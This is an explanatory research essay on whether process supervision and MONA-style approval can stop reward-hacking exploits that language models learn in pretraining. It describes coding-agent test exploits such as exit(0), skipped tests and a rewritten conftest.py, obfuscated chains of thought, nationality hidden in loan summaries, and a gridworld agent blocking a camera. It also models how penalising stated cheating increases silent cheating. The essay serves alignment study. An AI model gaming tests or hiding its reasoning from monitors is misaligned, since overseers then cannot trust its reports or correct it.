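# Can supervising reasoning steps stop exploits that a model already knows from pretraining?

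## What is supervised, and what it means for a strategy to come from pretraining

Step-level supervision, which many researchers call process supervision, trains language models by grading the intermediate steps of their work as well as, or instead of, the final result. Its advocates hope it will prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. Pretraining complicates this because the text models learn from explains how programs and test suites work, and probably also how people and machines have cheated on them. Grading the steps might stop a model from using what it knows about cheating, or it might only stop the model from writing that knowledge down.

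### A coding agent and its failing tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. In one kind of training task, it receives a small code repository in which some unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of the code) fail, and it earns a reward if every test passes at the end. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI models on tasks of this kind. The honest way to earn the reward is to write the missing code, but there are shortcuts. The agent can call `exit(0)`, which ends the program with the code for success before all the tests have run. It can raise `SkipTest`, an exception that makes Python's testing framework skip a test. If it has permission to edit the tests, it can change them until they pass.

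A model doesn't have to invent much to use an exploit such as calling exit(0). In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict a very large body of text, and if that text includes enough code, it will also include explanations of what exit(0) does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as a kind of imitation learning. Afterward, the model can continue a text roughly as its writers would have, including writers who cut corners.

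In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model makes many attempts at each task, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Under outcome supervision, the score depends only on the final result, so a repaired program and an early exit can earn the same reward. The early exit is an exploit, meaning a way to get a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

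A current model also writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that leads up to an action or answer. Outcome supervision doesn't grade this text separately but still shapes it, because RL reinforces whatever thoughts tend to precede a high score. Baker and colleagues argue that these thoughts will often be readable, because the model learned from human writing, and once it has written that it might skip some tests, skipping them becomes the more natural continuation. In one large training run, they used a second model, GPT-4o, as a reasoning monitor, which reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. The monitor caught 95% of the early exits and skipped tests when it saw both the thoughts and the actions, but 60% when it saw only the actions.

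RL often includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from the text it would have produced before RL began. Training then maximises

E[score] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before RL, and β sets the price of drift. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the texts that π now produces. Developers use it partly as a guard against reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that already lay close to the starting model.

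The more likely the starting model was to use an exploit, the smaller the penalty for learning to use it every time. Suppose the starting model exits early in one attempt out of a hundred. A model that always exits early, and otherwise writes as before, has drifted by log 100, or about 4.6. For an exploit with a starting chance of one in a billion, the drift is about 20.7. If β is 0.02 and a pass is worth one point, the penalty is 0.09 points for the first exploit and 0.41 for the second.

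An imported exploit is one that the model knew before RL began, rather than one it found by trial during RL. The two can be hard to tell apart. Baker and colleagues report that their agent discovered exit(0) during training, but it had almost certainly encountered the command before, and nobody established whether it had also encountered the idea that the command fools a grader. Asking whether the starting model *could* have produced the exploit doesn't help, because, as Wahi points out, a language model with ordinary sampling gives some positive probability to every string it can write, including strings that no practical number of attempts would produce. RL can only reward an exploit that appears in the model's samples, which happens almost at once if its chance is one in a hundred but may never happen if its chance is one in a billion.

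### Knowing an exploit, using it, and being paid for it

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to plant the knowledge deliberately. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented articles and papers, so that it learns chosen facts much as it would in pretraining. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used about 70,000 documents describing three exploits: the early exit, an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with, and a configuration file, conftest.py, that rewrites the test report to "passed".

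They then checked what the documents had changed before any RL took place. When they put general questions about reward hacking to the models, those trained on the documents mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, against 0–7% for models without that training. When they gave the same models vulnerable coding problems and no hints, the models almost never used the exploits, although the untrained versions never used them at all. Knowledge had moved a long way and readiness to use it had barely moved. (The mention rate is a rough gauge of knowledge, since a model may know a trick and not bring it up.)

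A model's readiness to use a strategy can also change without the model learning a new one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted after later training. The result concerns general conduct rather than test exploits, but it suggests that pretraining can supply inclinations as well as information.

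Supervision during RL most directly affects whether an exploit is rewarded, rather than whether the model knows about it or is inclined to use it. Farquhar and colleagues write that under their method, an agent may "know" an undetectable exploit but have no incentive to use it if the reward for it never reaches the action that sets it up. They concede that removing the incentive does not guarantee that a model will avoid exploits, because one with a settled character of its own may pursue exploits that RL never encouraged.

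A realistic aim for supervision is a model that still knows an exploit but doesn't use it. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a system prompt described several exploits to coding models and, in some versions, prohibited them. The models learned to use them during RL anyway. When the researchers questioned one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it could still identify the mechanisms as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. The knowledge here came from the prompt rather than pretraining, but the case shows how much a model's account of an exploit can differ from its use of it.

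### Two things called step-level supervision

The name covers two rather different practices, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the other.

One practice is to grade the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the coding case, a monitor checks the chain of thought, and the agent earns its reward only if the tests pass and the monitor flags nothing. Baker and colleagues describe this as a form of process supervision.

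In the other practice, an overseer scores each action the agent proposes, such as editing a file or writing a test, by how good an idea it seems in advance. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from Google DeepMind, is the most developed version. Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward expected to follow. MONA replaces that future reward with the overseer's approval. If the coding agent must first write its own tests and then write code to pass them, ordinary RL reinforces weak tests because they make the next step easier, whereas MONA gives the tests no credit for that.

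Cutting off the later reward is essential to this design. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if step scores simply go into ordinary RL, the agent has reason to follow a process that looks good and also collects the outcome reward, by whatever means. The method addresses exploits that need several steps working together, and Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot stop an exploit that fits into a single action. Calling exit(0) is a single action, as are many of the tricks a model could pick up from a programming forum, so stopping these depends on whether the overseer recognises them.

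Both practices go back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent named Arthur picks whichever action he expects a human named Hugh would rate most highly after long consideration. Christiano argued that because Arthur does not pursue a goal, a slightly wrong specification should make him lacklustre rather than hostile. However, the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less capable. Christiano also saw that Arthur might find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He proposed extending approval to the steps of Arthur's own thinking, so that choosing an action *because* it fools Hugh would itself fail to win approval. He said that probably the most important open question was whether anyone could build such an agent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

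The research organisation Ought turned the idea into a general programme. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places machine learning systems on a scale from those tuned on the quality of their results to those built from steps that people understand and endorse. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way: they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many such telescopes unfold. Ought called this kind of supervision safe "by construction" because the system has no outcome measure to game if someone understands each component's role and has good arguments that the component fills it. In 2022 and 2023, studies began to test step-level feedback on mathematics problems.

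Ought conceded that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, since training adjusts each layer to whatever makes the whole network work. Steven Byrnes presses on this weakness in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, observing that a sequence of printed steps looks like a process, but each step is itself the outcome of a black-box computation. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal never needed the thinking to be visible. The system could brainstorm unseen for five hours, provided it was sealed off from the world and the training signal came only from a human's judgement of the step it then proposed. Byrnes's black-box objection seems especially strong for exploits learned in pretraining, because the argument from construction requires people to understand what went into each component, and much of what went into a pretrained model was never inspected.

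### What can become of the exploit

Suppose the coding agent has been exiting early, and its developers add step-level supervision. The early exits may stop. They may continue openly, with the agent still writing that it intends to exit early, because the reward outweighs the penalty. Or they may continue while the chain of thought discusses the bug and never mentions exiting. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls the open kind explicit reward hacking and the unmentioned kind implicit reward hacking. Obfuscation occurs when training turns explicit hacking into implicit hacking, and Baker and colleagues found that penalising the thoughts can cause this. Models can also leave exploits out of their reasoning without such a penalty. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, models that had learned of the exploits from planted documents often did so, though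 they were not trained to conceal them.

An exploit such as exiting early can be missing from the chain of thought because the agent uses it out of habit, without reasoning about it. Golechha and colleagues saw runs in which the model worked on the real algorithm in its chain of thought but then submitted the exploit, and they suspect memorisation. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) treats the broader pattern as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, and the text does not contribute to the answer.

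In other cases the agent does work something out internally, such as which function the tests call. Every word a model writes involves a full pass through the network, so even irrelevant text gives it more computation. Researchers have trained models to keep up their performance while writing only rows of dots, though Liu and colleagues note that this behaviour has so far appeared only in heavily finetuned models. Habit and internal calculation are both unverbalized reasoning, which is computation that shapes the behaviour without appearing in the chain of thought.

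A model can also convey reasoning through text that looks innocent. Farquhar and colleagues built a task in which a model summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides from the summary alone. Using nationality helped the model score well, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary RL, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and its decisions followed that tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with identical figures, it warned of very little disposable income.

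Liu and colleagues propose a test for each case, all based on how probable the model's answer remains after someone tampers with the chain of thought. Their Necessity score removes the text altogether:

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

Here p is the answer's original probability and p′ is its probability without the text. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.01, the score is about 0.96, and the answer depended heavily on the text. If p′ is still 0.9, the score is zero, as one would expect of a habit. Substantivity replaces the text with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem, and a score near zero suggests that the model calculated the answer internally. Paraphrasability rewords the text but keeps its meaning, and a strongly negative score suggests that the wording itself carried a message. Liu and colleagues validated the scores on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained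 to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Exploits in real coding work are harder to assess, and the scores describe how the model reached an answer, not whether it cheated.

That last matter needs evidence from outside the chain of thought. If a monitor flags 57 out of 100 attempts before supervision and none afterwards, the agent may have stopped cheating, or it may cheat as often as before without writing about it. The monitor's record would be the same in both cases. Researchers distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what produced the behaviour, from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a given property of the behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is allowed to read. Checking either one for cheating requires some other way of knowing when the agent cheated.

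Baker and colleagues measured cheating by undoing the agent's edits to the tests. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed all the tests, then failed any of them once the originals were restored. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a checker that it can fool, and there is also one secure checker, so an exploit shows up when the two disagree. For the loans, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality and checked whether the model's score fell. None of these measures depends on the model's own account, but each finds only the cheating that its designers thought to look for. For instance, restoring the tests does not catch an agent that leaves them alone and hard-codes the expected answers, so Baker and colleagues treat their cheating rate as a lower bound.

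## Why a penalty on written reasoning can leave the behaviour in place

Fairly simple theory can suggest whether penalising an agent's written reasoning will stop it from cheating or only stop it from writing about the cheating. The theory uses how often the model chooses each strategy before RL begins and how much reward each strategy earns.

### What training can reach

RL can strengthen only the exploits that appear in the model's own attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models for producing one film quote, with no credit for a near miss. The result depended sharply on the starting model. Qwen2-7B produced the quote 3.52% of the time before RL and 99.9% of the time afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10.0%. Qwen3-8B never produced it, before or after RL. But when the researchers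 first finetuned Qwen3-8B on the quote, its starting rate rose to 42.8% and the same RL took it to 100%. Pretraining does roughly the same for a well-known exploit as that finetuning did for the quote.

A model that knows the parts of an exploit may still not learn to combine them through RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, then used RL on problems that needed both operations in sequence. Before RL, each model could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems in 64 tries at each. After RL, two of the three still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in about 48% of its attempts. Judging by the logs, Gemma improved because it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before RL, given 64 tries at each, so RL had some successes to reward. Adding 100 worked examples of whole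 sequences before RL was enough for Qwen3-1.7B to improve too, from 6% before RL to 45% after it.

By analogy, a coding model might know what exit(0) does and that a grader reads the exit code, without ever connecting the two facts. Text that describes the whole trick would supply that connection.

Researchers disagree about whether RL ever adds abilities that the starting model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that trained models tend to produce responses already present in the starting model, because attempts that stray far from it usually fail. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the starting model. But Qu cites experiments in which RL taught models to combine skills they had only learned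 separately. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) focuses on which outputs a model can reach in practice, since training can raise an output's probability from negligible to high enough that it appears in samples.

This dispute matters less for short exploits like the early exit, because models already produce them. The theory below covers both imported exploits and exploits found during RL, because it depends on how often the model uses an exploit at the start, not on where the model learned it. Models tend to use imported exploits more often at the start.

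### Where a KL penalty lets training settle

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible result of training has an exact form:

share after training = starting share × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the shares add up to one. When training has reached its best point, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the total. Each unit of probability added to an option gains that option's reward and increases the drift penalty by β · (log(new share/starting share) + 1). So reward − β · log(new share/starting share) must be the same for every option, and rearranging gives the formula. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had also derived it, and people finetuning language models largely rediscovered it.

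Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the prior no longer has any effect, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some developers leave the penalty out.

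*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant properties of the formula. Two options with equal rewards keep their starting probability ratio, whatever β is. If their rewards differ, the ratio shifts towards the higher-reward option by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap, so when β is 0.2, a gap of 1 multiplies the ratio by e⁵, or about 148.

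Strictly, the formula applies to each complete text a model might write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states it for a short list of actions, each with an expected payoff. The example below uses that form, treating each *kind* of attempt as one action. Some empirical evidence supports grouping attempts this way. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, grouped solutions to mathematics problems by whether training on one also strengthened the other, and the groups corresponded to recognisable methods of solution. Because of this simplification, the model in the example can switch between honest work and cheating but can't get better at honest work.

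### Three kinds of attempt

Suppose the coding agent faces bugs so hard that its honest attempts pass the tests only 2% of the time. Before RL, 90% of its attempts are honest. In 9% it writes that it will exit early and then does so, and in the remaining 1% it exits early without mentioning it. Early exits always pass, a pass earns 1, and β is 0.2. Under outcome supervision alone, the three weights are:

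honest: 0.90 × exp(0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.99

stated exploit: 0.09 × exp(1/0.2) ≈ 13.36

silent exploit: 0.01 × exp(1/0.2) ≈ 1.48

Dividing each by their total of 15.84 gives the final shares. Exploits make up about 94% of attempts, and the stated share of exploits is still 90%, because stated and unstated exploits earn the same reward.

Now the developers add a reasoning monitor that subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the agent states its intent to cheat. A stated exploit then earns a net reward of zero, and its weight falls from 13.36 to 0.09. The other two weights don't change, so the total is now 2.57. Exploits fall to about 61% of attempts, and the agent states its intent in only about 6% of them.

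| Case | Honest | Stated exploit | Silent exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| RL, no penalty on reasoning | 6.3% | 84.3% | 9.4% |
| RL with the penalty | 38.7% | 3.5% | 57.8% |
| Penalty, but silent exploits start at 0.01% | 90.6% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| Penalty, but honest attempts pass half the time | 87.4% | 0.7% | 11.8% |

The penalty has cut stated cheating from 84% of attempts to under 4%, but actual cheating has dropped by only about a third. Someone reading only the chain of thought would therefore overestimate how well the penalty worked. Silent exploits are six times as common as they would have been without the penalty, even though their reward is unchanged, because the stated exploit no longer takes up most of the total. A harsher penalty would barely help. Even with an unlimited penalty for stating the intent, silent exploits would still make up 60% of attempts.

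This is obfuscation in the sense defined earlier. It doesn't require any intent to hide or knowledge of a monitor, because training raises the probability of whichever option still earns reward.

Adding the penalty late can make things worse. Suppose the developers first train without it, notice the cheating, and only then add the monitor, measuring drift from the model they have at that point. Silent exploits start this second round at 9.4% and honest attempts at 6.3%. By the same formula, silent exploits finish at about 94%.

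### Whether the exploit needs writing down, and whether honest work pays

The penalty fails in the main example because the agent can already exploit silently, which earns the full reward. If silent exploits start at 0.01% instead of 1%, with the difference going to honest attempts, they end near 1%. In that case, total exploits fall from 93% without the penalty to about 9% with it. Most of the remaining exploits are still stated in the written reasoning, so a larger penalty would help.

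The effect of the penalty therefore depends largely on whether the model can carry out the exploit without writing out its reasoning. Calling exit(0) takes a few characters, but an agent that has to study an unfamiliar grader, find a flaw and construct an input to trigger it will usually fail if it skips the writing. Silent versions of that kind of exploit are rare at first and get little reward. I expect exploits known from pretraining to tend to be easy to carry out silently, because someone else has already worked them out and the model only has to recall the result, but this is a conjecture that experiments need to test.

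Whether a rare silent exploit stays rare depends on β. The exploit overtakes honest work if honest attempts initially outnumber it by a factor of less than exp((1 − h)/β), where h is the success rate of honest attempts. In the main example, that threshold is about 134 and the actual ratio is 90, so the exploit overtakes. If β were 0.05, the threshold would be in the hundreds of millions. An exploit that started at 0.01% of attempts would then grow to nearly all of them, provided that training ran long enough to sample it, which would initially happen about once in 10,000 attempts.

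The threshold also depends on how often honest attempts pass. If they pass half the time, silent exploits end near 12% instead of 58%. If they always passed, silent exploits would end at about 1.1%, which is their starting ratio of one to ninety. A penalty on written reasoning can't push silent exploits below that ratio, so developers would have to reduce the reward for the silent exploit itself, for instance by repairing the tests.

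Real training can also improve honest attempts, which the example has so far ruled out. Applying the formula to individual attempts allows for this, because the few honest attempts that pass then get the same boost as the exploits. Silent exploits then end at about 29%. Dymetman proves that with pass/fail rewards, the ideal result approaches the starting model with its failures filtered out as β shrinks toward zero. If penalised attempts count as failures, 1.8% of the starting model's attempts were honest repairs that passed and 1% were silent exploits, so silent exploits would approach 36%.

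Actual networks may not get near this ideal. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the filtered model, a small β pushes it to concentrate on a handful of passing outputs. Huang and colleagues likewise prove that a large enough reward gap, relative to β, drives nearly all the probability onto one strategy. If training has to settle on one habit, a short exploit that works on every task seems a likelier candidate than a different repair for every program. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training with unreliable graders, offers limited comfort: any KL penalty keeps the share of bad answers below 100%, but a weak one may keep it only just below. (Later experiments measure what a KL penalty does to hacking in practice.)

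Grading steps can also help by rewarding honest progress. On one problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Clay and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 3.9% of the time before RL and 10.2% after RL that rewarded only the final answer. When a grading model also gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, success rose to 92.2%. This was an idealised test on a single problem whose solution the researchers knew, but it suggests that rewarding good steps could work better than penalising bad sentences against an exploit the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Partial credit could also teach the model a long exploit if the grader mistook its early stages for progress.

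### The unseen process behind each step

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes objects that a black box produces each printed step. He distinguishes the plan, which is to grade the printed steps, from the hope that nothing else relevant happens between them. In the main example, something else relevant does happen between them in 58% of attempts.

Byrnes later concluded that he had misread Karnofsky's version of the proposal. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky aims only to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour. He worries that an AI will do something slightly problematic that nobody notices, get better results, and become bolder through training. Karnofsky's design prevents this because training responds only to an overseer's judgement of the proposed step, never to what the step later achieves. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem Karnofsky is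 targeting, but thinks an AI could still acquire dangerous goals that no one rewarded.

That defence doesn't cover a penalty on written reasoning, because the test suite, one of the coding agent's two sources of reward in the example, still gives full reward for every silent exit. Training therefore keeps reinforcing the kind of unnoticed misbehaviour that Karnofsky wants to leave unrewarded. To follow his design, the developers would have to stop rewarding passed tests and ask an overseer to judge the proposed code, which is close to what MONA does.

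Byrnes grants that even then, training would favour steps that look better to overseers than they are. Karnofsky answers that this tendency is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. This answer is less reassuring for coding, where work that looks better than it is may be what the developers were trying to prevent.

### When cheating is human-typical

Byrnes also discusses a more hopeful argument based on pretraining. Suppose a developer could build a very powerful AI almost entirely by training it to imitate human text, with only a trace of RL. Byrnes would then mostly expect the AI to plan ahead only when both the means and the ends are typical of humans, which a coup against humanity is not. He doubts that this method could produce such a powerful AI. He also doubts that process-based supervision supports the argument, and thinks this supervision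 may undermine it if the AI does a lot of unseen brainstorming between steps.

Cheating on tests, however, is quite typical of humans. Students copy answers, and programmers with a deadline sometimes disable a failing test. The goal, getting credit for less work, is ordinary too. So an argument that a coup is unlikely doesn't show that exiting early to pass a test is also unlikely.

In the formula, a behaviour's starting share depends roughly on how typical it is of human text. A coup may start so close to zero that RL never samples it. A test exploit may start at one attempt in a hundred, which is enough for it to win in the main example. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its imitation of people, including people who cheat. From the start, the model probably does some of this cheating without mentioning it, because programmers who hard-code an expected answer seldom add a comment saying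 so.

Human writing also contains many examples of honest work and of disapproval of cheating, which should raise the starting share of honest attempts. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that developers could shift these shares by choosing what the model trains on. Byrnes cautions that his views assume future AI will learn mainly by a kind of RL that resembles learning in the human brain, and that they may not apply to language models.

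### Does judging one step at a time change what the agent learns?

Karnofsky's design is a form of myopic training, in which an agent learns only from the reward for its next step. Critics of myopic training argue that it changes less than it appears to. Their case begins with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. An ordinary RL agent, which does count later rewards, would learn to make the same choices if its reward were

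R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose an overseer gives 0.2 to writing weak tests, 0.8 to writing thorough ones, and 1 to the best final step after either. With γ at 1, the equivalent rewards for the first step are −0.8 and −0.2. Adding the 1 that the agent collects at the end brings the totals back to 0.2 and 0.8. Both kinds of training favour the same choices, so an agent that plans far ahead could do well under either, and short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking.

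Ordinary and myopic agents are no longer equivalent if they can tamper with their own reward, because only the ordinary agent has a reason to work toward tampering. The critics give this little weight because an agent is unlikely to discover a way to tamper by chance. If it does tamper, they argue, it already knew what it was doing, and the real problem is how it came to want to. This argument seems right for rewriting the training code but wrong for calling exit(0). A pretrained model may well try exit(0) during ordinary sampling, with no settled aim, and a reward for passing tests will then strengthen that behaviour.

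The critics' other main argument is that an overseer who can predict where each step will lead may also be open to being fooled by what they predict. The overseer needs this foresight to train a capable agent without waiting for results. The critics imagine an AI writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda for AI planned for later chapters. An overseer who works out those chapters to judge the first paragraph would read the propaganda in the process.

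Defenders of myopic training reply that people make safer mistakes when they approve actions than when they specify rewards. For example, an RL agent in a boat-racing game went in circles because that scored points, and a person approving each move would have stopped it. Critics answer that a person watching that closely could have corrected the reward instead. They would rather add some step-by-step approval to training that still rewards outcomes. For a coding agent, though, that compromise would again reward silent exploits, unless the overseer's disapproval of the code outweighed the reward.

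An overseer who reads a proposed edit can easily reject a bare exit(0), but code that handles only the tested inputs is harder to spot. An overseer who runs more tests to find it is judging outcomes again.

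## Experiments that reward each step by an overseer's approval

Google DeepMind's MONA method replaces the reward from later steps with an overseer's approval of each step. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary RL on three tasks in which an early step can set up a later exploit. Two used language models, and the third used a small simulated world. The researchers did not design the tasks to study exploits known from pretraining or establish which exploits the language models already knew, but several of their results depend on what the starting model was inclined to do.

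### What an agent gains from a step

For an agent in situation sᵢ, ordinary RL favours the action aᵢ with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for a step, γ sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the ways the rest of the task might go. MONA drops everything in the brackets and favours the action with the highest value of

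r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each objective gives the agent an incentive to control. They draw the task as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something in the graph if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under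 MONA, later rewards don't count when training adjusts the current action, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of that action, the immediate reward and the approval.

The proof takes a few lines because the result follows almost directly from MONA's objective. The theorem concerns only what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out exploits that come from a character the model acquired earlier. The agent also still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

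### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback on every step and differed only in whether earlier steps were also credited with reward from later ones. So if MONA agents cheated less, it could not be because their overseer noticed more.

The first task represents a situation in which a developer has to rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a short programming problem and wrote ten unit tests for it. It then wrote code and earned a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. A second copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, and these ratings determined a separate reward for the tests, with a tenth of the weight. The second copy was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem.

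Suppose that thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the agent's code then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get a rating of 0.8 and the code passes them all. (These numbers are illustrative and leave out the length penalty.) With later rewards at full weight, ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with a tenth of the rating plus the fraction of tests passed, which comes to 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for the thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for the trivial ones. MONA credits the step with only the rating term, which is 0.09 for the thorough tests and 0.08 for the trivial ones. Given the same feedback, ordinary RL therefore favours the trivial tests and MONA the thorough ones.

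The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better code than at the start. By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agents had begun to cheat heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. That code is eight characters longer and loses 0.016 points under the length penalty, which may be part of why the ordinary agent avoided it. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on returning a constant.

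Ordinary RL agents scored higher than MONA agents on tests that the agents wrote themselves, but lower on reliable tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers also confirmed that MONA agents tried the exploit of writing weak tests during training, but training did not reinforce it. MONA's success was therefore not merely due to its agents never finding the exploit.

### Loan decisions

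In the loan task described earlier, a model decides from its own summary of an application. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that a simple rule, accepting anyone whose income exceeded their expenses, was right 70% of the time, while deciding by nationality was right 100% of the time. Each right decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

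Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents ended up near that limit, while the ordinary RL agents went well above it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply and the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The ordinary agents' summaries evidently conveyed nationality, yet the average penalty from the monitor for mentioning it stayed below 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both kinds of agent.

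To see how the exploit developed, the researchers gave the ordinary agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agents, so the agents were mostly slanting their summaries in ways that any reader would follow. Later the agents did better than the copy, which suggests that they had learned to read their own hints. People often slant summaries, so the agents may well have picked up that habit in pretraining, but they seem to have learned to read their private hints during RL.

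### A box in front of the camera

The third task uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. Its designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole. Fifty moves subtract only 0.5 points, so pushing in the second box always increases the total reward.

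To create the approval reward, the researchers first trained a well-behaved agent that pushed in only one box. They then scored each action by how much reward this agent could expect if it took over afterwards. That agent would never exploit a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

MONA agents learned to push in a single box. The researchers also lengthened the horizon, so that an agent counted its actual rewards over the next several steps and relied on approval only after that. Cheating appeared once the horizon was long enough to cover both blocking the camera and collecting the second box. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe, although a developer wouldn't normally know how many steps an exploit needs.

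The MONA researchers also added random errors to the approval. In an interview with Filan (2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, said these errors did much less harm than he had expected. An agent with unreliable approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but horizons of very roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced good behaviour. Lindner added that random errors are fairly benign. An overseer who consistently favoured steps that happened to set up exploits would be a bigger problem.

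*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the only follow-up from that year considered here, analysed gridworld data that Google DeepMind had released. Agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the reported contrast, but they come from the original training runs, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did not attempt either language-model task.

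### What the starting model brings with it

In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality in its summary. This made almost no difference. The agent trained with ordinary RL still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it by other means.

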